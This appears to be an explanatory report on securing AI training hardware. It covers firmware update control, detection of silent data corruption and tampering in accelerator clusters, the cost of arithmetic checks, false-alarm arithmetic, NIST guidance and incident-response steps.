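A chip's maker might issue an update that restricts it, stop issuing updates because of a dispute or an embargo, or already have hidden something in the firmware. The available remedies address different problems.

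| Remedy | Blocks a restrictive update | Helps find a hidden function | Provides fixes if the maker stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's second signature | Yes | No | No |
| Owner installs its own keys | Yes | No | Only with source code |
| Open firmware | No | Yes | Only if the chip accepts the owner's build |
| Offline updates | Yes, if staff test them first | No | No |
| Source escrow | No | Yes, once the code is released | Only if the chip accepts the owner's build |
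| Domestic design | Only if the domestic maker refuses to issue one | No | Yes, if the maker is willing and able |

Caliptra supports a second firmware signature from the owner, which lets the owner decline an unwanted release. An owner that declines a release also goes without the security fixes in it, and still can't write its own firmware. OpenTitan goes further and lets a new owner install its own keys for the later stages of firmware, but the owner then has to sign, test and patch that firmware.

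Accelerator makers have commercial reasons to refuse owners their own signing keys, since an owner could unlock features that the maker sells separately. Governments that want dependable checks on exported chips have a reason too, because a foreign buyer who can replace the firmware can remove a location check from it.

Open firmware makes hidden functions much easier to find, but it also reveals some of the maker's trade secrets and lets attackers study the code. NVIDIA published the source code of its Linux kernel driver in 2022 but kept the GPU firmware closed. Even open firmware doesn't give the owner control if the chip rejects modified versions. Programmers call this "tivoization", after the TiVo video recorder, which ran open-source Linux but would not start altered copies of it.

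Offline updates are the easiest remedy to adopt now. Staff download each release, test it on a few machines and carry it into a cluster that has no outside connection. A remote command then has no direct route in, though a shutdown date already written into the firmware would still take effect. The operator gives up services such as Fleet Intelligence, gets urgent fixes later and relies on older information about revoked certificates.

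Source escrow means that the maker deposits its code with a third party, who gives it to the buyer if the maker goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The deposit should include the build tools, and someone should test that the code compiles, or the buyer may receive files that nobody can use. Even then, the chip will reject the new build unless the chip accepts the owner's key. Depositing the maker's private key would let the buyer sign its own builds, but it would endanger every other customer whose chips accept the same key. An embargo might also forbid the escrow agent from handing over the code.

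Domestic design puts the signing key under the jurisdiction of the buyer's own government, which is why China's Ministry of State Security recommended domestic chips for sensitive posts in July 2025. Few countries could design their own chips, and those that do can face years of development, slower chips and a smaller choice of suppliers. An American developer using NVIDIA GPUs already has domestically designed chips but still can't change their firmware. Domestic design mainly protects a government against foreign governments, while a private company may have just as much reason to worry about its own government.

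Most private buyers will have to rely on offline updates, a second signature where the chip allows one, and the contract. In the contract, they can ask the maker to promise to sign security fixes for as long as they expect to run the hardware, to announce any release that removes a function, and to offer security fixes separately from such releases. The buyer can sue if the maker breaks these promises for its own benefit, but the contract will probably excuse the maker if a government ordered it to break them.

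## How operators watch for abnormal hardware behaviour

Whatever the contract terms, the owner has to detect abnormal accelerator behaviour by monitoring thousands of machines and deciding which unusual readings to investigate.

An anomaly is a departure from a stated baseline, a record of how a device normally behaves under given conditions. To judge whether 80°C is abnormal for an accelerator, operators need a record of how hot accelerators in that position usually run under full load, such as 60 to 70°C. The baseline can come from the device's own history, from identical devices nearby or from the maker's published limits. A device's history can't reveal tampering that happened before delivery, and comparing it with identical devices won't expose a change they all share. The maker's limits are usually wide because they have to suit every customer.

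Most anomalies have one of four causes:

| Cause | Typical pattern | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | One device, often getting worse | An arithmetic unit that starts making mistakes after a year | Replace the device |
| Design fault | Every device of the same model, in the same conditions | A wrong setting in the maker's signed firmware | Install the maker's fix |
| Misconfiguration | Machines that staff set up together, starting after a change | A fan limit set too low during an update | Correct the setting |
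| Tampering | Whatever the attacker chose | A controller with altered firmware | Isolate the device and investigate |

An individual chip can also leave the factory with a defect, which looks like early wear. Tampering can look like any of the other causes. Altered firmware on a whole batch would look like a design fault, and a single altered board would look like a worn one.

### What the signals can reveal

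| Signal | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Changed measurement | Altered or outdated firmware, changed security settings | Code altered in memory after start-up, hidden circuits |
| Unexpected management traffic | An intruder using a controller, an implant contacting its owner | Sabotage that needs no outside contact |
| Power and temperature | Failed cooling, work that nobody scheduled | Most wrong arithmetic |
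| Error counters | Failing memory or links | Faults in circuits that have no counter |
| Link faults | A bad cable or transceiver | Deliberate failures that look like a bad batch |
| Wrong arithmetic | A faulty or sabotaged chip | Whether wear or sabotage caused it |

Management traffic has the simplest baseline, because a management controller should communicate with only a few machines. If a controller that has only communicated with two administrative servers tries to reach the internet, operators should investigate. On the isolated networks that the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for, any attempt at an outside connection would stand out.

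Many hardware readings pass through the management controller, and attackers have taken over controllers through flaws in their genuine firmware. An operator should therefore compare some readings with a source that the controller doesn't handle. If the controllers in a rack report idle trays while the power shelves are delivering 100 kilowatts, one set of readings is wrong.

Some faults slow a machine without making it fail, and the other machines then have to wait for it. *GUARD*, a system for monitoring large training clusters, looks for these slow machines. The usual tests before a job often miss them because they check whether a GPU works, not how fast it works.

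### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is the hardest anomaly to notice because the hardware raises no error. Engineers first studied it at scale in ordinary servers. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) drew on data from hundreds of thousands of machines and described a CPU fault that made rows disappear from a database. Such faults could take months to trace.

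Accelerators have made the problem more common because their circuits are denser, according to Meta (2025). Meta put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of error that cosmic rays cause.

GPUs can also develop faults with age. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in *SDCs in the Wild*. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% at around one year. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits, so even a perfect acceptance test on delivery day would have missed most of these faults.

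#### What a wrong bit does

Training commonly uses a 16-bit number format with eight bits for the exponent, which sets the size of the number. For 0.001 the exponent bits are 01110101. If a fault flips the fifth bit from 0 to 1, the number becomes 256 times larger, or 0.256. If it flips the second bit from 1 to 0, the number shrinks almost to zero.

Real faults often corrupt more than one bit of a result. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU for more than three million simulator hours, and most of the bit flips changed several bits at once. Some faults turned results into zeros, infinities or NaN ("not a number", the value a computer gives for an impossible calculation). On one faulty ByteDance GPU, a multiplication that should have given −8.58 × 10²⁰ sometimes gave almost zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

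A bad result from one accelerator can spread because accelerators training the same model average their gradients, the values used to update the weights at each step. A NaN ("not a number", an invalid result) soon reaches every accelerator and usually stops the job. A wrong but plausible number also enters the average, but training continues.

#### How often it happens

The reported rates count different things:

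| Report | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, training Llama 3 | Interruptions over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs | 6 |
| Google, training Gemini | Estimated events | One every week or two |
| Meta, 2025 | Faults across its fleet | About one per thousand devices |
| ByteDance, 2026 | Incidents found by continuous checks over 35 million GPU-hours | 18, on 13 GPUs |

*LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites the two earlier figures as evidence that such events have become routine at scale. In Meta's run, however, hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), so the six interruptions were only 1% to 2% of all failures.

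The last row comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). ByteDance had 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million, while Meta's six interruptions amount to about one per 3.5 million. Meta counted only faults that stopped the job, whereas 15 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused no visible failure. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators runs for 2.4 million GPU-hours a day, so at ByteDance's rate it would have slightly more than one incident daily. The rate should fall as operators remove bad devices. ByteDance had 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second.

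#### How a training run reveals it

If a hardware fault causes a crash, the location of the crash may be misleading. In one ByteDance job, a GPU miscounted some data and the program failed later, at a line of code that was correct. Engineers tend to suspect their own software first, and Zheng and colleagues say this often wastes weeks.

Another sign is a jump in the loss, which measures how badly the model is predicting. ByteDance's engineers restarted one job ten times from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two, then jumped again in later runs at different steps. A software bug would usually cause a jump at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

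The most damaging faults may cause no jump in the loss. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately corrupted calculations while training two small models. Errors in the part of the model that decides which earlier words are relevant barely changed the loss at first but left some of the largest errors at the end of training. Errors in most other parts caused bigger jumps that faded. The faults were artificial and the models had fewer than 150 million parameters, so the effects could be weaker or stronger in a frontier model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used real faulty machines and models with billions of parameters. Zheng and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model's weights can drift badly while its loss curve looks normal.

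### Checking the arithmetic

Temperatures and error counters are little help in finding defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found no difference between defective and healthy GPUs in clock speed, temperature, error counts or status registers, so operators have to check the results of the GPUs' computations.

#### Doing the calculation twice

Operators can check for abnormal behaviour by running the same calculation on two accelerators and comparing the results. Repeating everything would take half the cluster, so they repeat only part of the work. Meta describes a scheme in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen training steps. If the results from a spare and a working machine differ, training halts while staff investigate both machines, then continues on replacements.

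Comparing two accelerators' results to find a fault works only if healthy accelerators produce identical results. They normally don't, because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Accelerators often add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so two healthy ones can produce different results. ByteDance made its training software add numbers in the same order every time. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

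Training already repeats some work to save memory, discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Lei and colleagues compare hashes of the two versions, which adds very little overhead. The same GPU usually computes both versions, so the method detects only intermittent faults, because a chip that made the same mistake every time would produce matching hashes.

#### Checksums

A checksum tests a matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training, without repeating it. Suppose a chip multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The checker can get the same totals by a shorter route. It adds up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by those two numbers:

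1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If the chip had returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 and the check would fail. Multiplying two 4,000-by-4,000 matrices takes 64 billion multiplications by the ordinary method, but the check takes only 16 million.

Rounding makes this harder, since the two totals rarely agree exactly in a 16-bit format. Lei and colleagues added up the results inside the chip at 32-bit precision, before the final rounding, which exposed errors about 10,000 times smaller than a 16-bit checksum could. When a checksum looked suspicious, the system recalculated that piece while the GPU would otherwise have been waiting for data, and reported a fault only if the recalculation confirmed it.

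#### Known-answer tests

An operator can test a device by giving it a problem whose answer is already known. Meta runs such tests during maintenance and covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Shorter tests run alongside ordinary work and cover the fleet in days. Meta also checks a cluster by running a few steps of a model whose correct behaviour it knows.

The tests are poor at finding faults that depend on particular inputs. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's thorough diagnostics, which take hours, on eight faulty machines and caught two. All eight had passed stress tests before entering service, so the easily detected faults had already been screened out. One GPU with a memory fault passed every test after a restart, and the fault returned a month later.

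| Check | Reported cost | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating everything on a second accelerator | Half the cluster | A fault that both accelerators share |
| Checksums plus comparison of work that training already repeats | 0.86% in production, up to 2.6% with every multiplication checked | Operations that the checks don't cover |
| Recalculating the most sensitive part, with light monitoring elsewhere (Xia and colleagues) | 1.65% to 6.76% | Small errors in the parts with light monitoring |
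| Watching for harmful changes to the weights | 11% to 12% | Errors that cause small changes |
| Known-answer tests | Up to several hours per machine out of service | Faults that need other inputs |

The fourth method comes from *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), which calls it lightweight. Xia and colleagues measured its overhead using their own version on two small models, and the overhead might be lower with other versions or models.

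An overhead of 0.86% is equivalent to leaving 860 of 100,000 accelerators idle. That is probably worthwhile for a long training run, since a single undetected fault can waste weeks of work on the whole cluster. More intensive checking can slow the work much more. When Zheng and colleagues recorded the results of every operation, the calculation took nearly eight times as long. It doesn't always find more faults, since heavy monitoring made two defective GPUs produce fewer errors, apparently by changing the timing that triggered them.

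### Whether sabotage could pass for a fault

Sabotage of a single accelerator could easily be mistaken for wear, since either can make a device occasionally return a wrong number for certain inputs while still passing the vendor's tests. Staff would normally remove the device without investigating further, which would also end the sabotage. An attacker who wanted to hold back a whole training run would need to corrupt many devices or remain undetected for a long time.

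This kind of attack has a precedent in software. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) analyses a sabotage tool, with components from 2005, that altered high-precision calculation programs in memory. The tool also spread between machines so that a whole facility would get equivalent wrong answers, and an engineer who repeated a calculation on another computer would see nothing odd. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, against Iran. Nobody has publicly shown the same thing in accelerator firmware, but the idea transfers easily.

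Methods that compare accelerators with one another would fail to detect a malicious firmware update installed on all of them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't identify a fault if every copy of the calculation is wrong in the same way. They consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. That is a good argument about wear, but a malicious update would reach thousands of GPUs at once and give them all the same fault. Zheng and colleagues fall back on machines known to be good and the vendor's diagnostics, which wouldn't help if the vendor's firmware was the problem.

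An operator can check a result more independently by repeating the calculation on a different kind of processor, such as a CPU or another company's accelerator. Meta trains some models on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training loss agrees to within 0.3%. This suggests there are no large errors, but careful sabotage could cause a difference smaller than that. Comparing individual calculations would be a stricter test.

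A saboteur could also defeat a simple checksum by making errors that cancel. In the example above, a first row of (20, 21) instead of (19, 22) still adds up to 41. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published the remedy in the 1970s, which is to multiply the entries by secret random numbers before adding them. With 3 and 7, the correct row gives 19 × 3 + 22 × 7 = 211, and the false one gives 20 × 3 + 21 × 7 = 207. The operator has to choose the numbers after the accelerator has delivered its answer, and run the check on a CPU because an altered accelerator could falsify it. A CPU could do this for a small random sample of calculations.

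Errors confined to one part of a chip can point to wear. On one ByteDance GPU, errors appeared at regular intervals in the output, and engineers traced them to a single arithmetic unit. Errors that begin on many GPUs after the same update suggest a firmware problem, deliberate or not, though the training software could also be the cause. Lei and colleagues' system once raised an alarm that was caused by a bug in ByteDance's own code.

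### One tampered accelerator among 100,000

Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators, one of which someone has tampered with. A detector examines each one every day. It has a 90% chance of flagging the tampered accelerator and a 0.1% chance of flagging a healthy one by mistake. This sounds accurate, but the detector will raise about 100 false alarms a day (99,999 × 0.001) and 0.9 genuine ones on average. The chance that any given alarm is genuine is

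0.9 / (0.9 + 99.999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 in 100 alarms would therefore be false. If each alarm took half an hour to investigate, investigators would spend 50 hours a day on them. If each also put a GB300 compute tray out of service for a day, about 400 GPUs would sit idle.

A second signal can help if it responds to something different. Suppose it also has a 90% chance of flagging the tampered accelerator, and the operator investigates only when both signals flag the same accelerator. The chance of catching the tampered accelerator on a given day falls to 81% if the two signals miss independently.

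| Second signal | False alarms left per day | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.9% |
| Flags 1% of healthy accelerators, independently of the first | 1 | 45% |
| Flags 0.1% of healthy accelerators, independently of the first | 0.1 | 89% |
| Flags half of the healthy accelerators that the first one flagged | 50 | 1.6% |

The last row shows why independence matters more than accuracy here. High temperature and low clock speed are a poor pair of signals because one blocked cooling pipe causes both, since a hot GPU slows itself down. A changed firmware measurement and an unexpected network connection are a better pair because few ordinary faults cause both.

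Running the detector again on later days can also provide a second signal. If its false alarms are random and occur 0.1% of the time, a healthy accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing three days in a row. But an accelerator with an ordinary permanent fault would also fail every day, and at Meta's rate the cluster would contain about 100 accelerators with real arithmetic faults. Even proof that a chip calculates wrongly would therefore leave odds of about 100 to 1 that it was defective rather than tampered with.

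How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on how much work each one causes. Xia and colleagues' monitor raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps. At ten seconds a step, that would be about five a day for a single job. This is tolerable because the software just repeats the step, but it would be far too many if each alarm required a technician. Lei and colleagues' system confirms a fault by recalculation before calling anyone, but it also issues warnings about results it hasn't recalculated. Of the 21 such warnings during the deployment, 11 led to the discovery of faulty GPUs and six came from one GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce.

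### What NIST wants from large computing systems

Operators can use a second signal only if someone recorded it. The final version of NIST's SP 800-234, published in May (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), tailors 60 of NIST's general security controls to high-performance computing, including AI training.

The public draft of NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) divides a system into zones for user access, management, computing and storage. Logging everything would slow the system and fill its storage, so the draft gives the highest priority to logs from the management zone and the lowest to those from computing and storage. This ranking suits a search for tampering, because an intruder in the management zone can reach many machines. It is less helpful for finding arithmetic errors, which occur in the computing zone.

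NIST also recommended these adjustments in the draft:

- Operators should check the integrity of system software and firmware, but needn't apply the same control to programs that users install themselves.
- They should consider checking the hardware inventory over a separate channel or while machines are idle, because ordinary office tools can slow the system or give wrong results.
- They should respond quickly if central logging fails, because machines without disks have nowhere else to keep their logs.
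- They should clear a user's data from an accelerator before giving it to someone else.

The draft also says that scanning one of a group of identical machines may be enough. That is reasonable for finding known flaws in shared software, but it would almost certainly miss a single altered machine, so operators should still attest every accelerator. Only the last item in the list deals specifically with accelerators, and none of the tailored controls includes testing their arithmetic.

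### From alarm to repair

Caliptra follows NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193). Under these guidelines, a device should protect its firmware, detect corruption in firmware or critical settings, and recover from a good copy that the corrupted firmware could not have changed.

A worn GPU with intact firmware can meet all of these requirements and still give wrong answers. Automatic recovery can also erase evidence that firmware was altered, so a buyer should ask whether the device first records the event and saves the altered firmware.

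An operator can't investigate 100 alarms a day in depth. For most of them, it makes sense to take the accelerator out of service, repeat the calculation and replace the part if it fails again. ByteDance first splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares hashes of their results to narrow the fault to a group of machines. It restarts the job without that group from the last good checkpoint within an hour of the alarm, and engineers find the individual GPU afterwards. Zheng and colleagues report finding 40 defective GPUs this way.

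When a second signal suggests tampering, the response needs more care:

1. The scheduler stops sending work to the machine, and staff disconnect its networks but leave the power on to preserve any code that exists only in memory.
2. Staff copy the logs to another computer and request a fresh attestation report over an isolated connection.
3. They switch the machine off, read the firmware directly from its flash chips with an external device, and record a hash of each copy.
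4. They search the rest of the cluster for the same firmware, the same network contacts and the same errors.
5. They write the approved firmware to the flash chips directly, including the backup, since an altered controller could pretend to have installed an update.
6. They attest the machine again and rerun the work that triggered the alarm.

Step 4 is urgent because one altered controller may have given an intruder access to others. The saved firmware also helps engineers find the cause. They can load it onto a spare board on an isolated network, and if the fault appears there too, the firmware is responsible. If the original board still fails with approved firmware, the cause is probably in the hardware, most likely a defect. A hidden circuit would behave the same way, though, and only a laboratory could tell the two apart.

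Operators normally return a worn accelerator to its supplier. The supplier may find nothing, because its diagnostics are likely to be the same ones that missed the fault before, and a restart may have hidden it. The operator should therefore send a program that reproduces the error. The original training job would reproduce the error but could expose the model, so engineers should reduce it to the one failing operation, with made-up numbers of the same size. They should also record the serial number in case the part comes back as a refurbished spare.

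If the operator suspects the supplier itself, it shouldn't send back its only evidence. It can keep the board and give a copy of the firmware to an independent laboratory. Many warranties require the customer to return a failed part to get a replacement, so a buyer who wants to keep suspect parts needs to negotiate that right before signing the contract.
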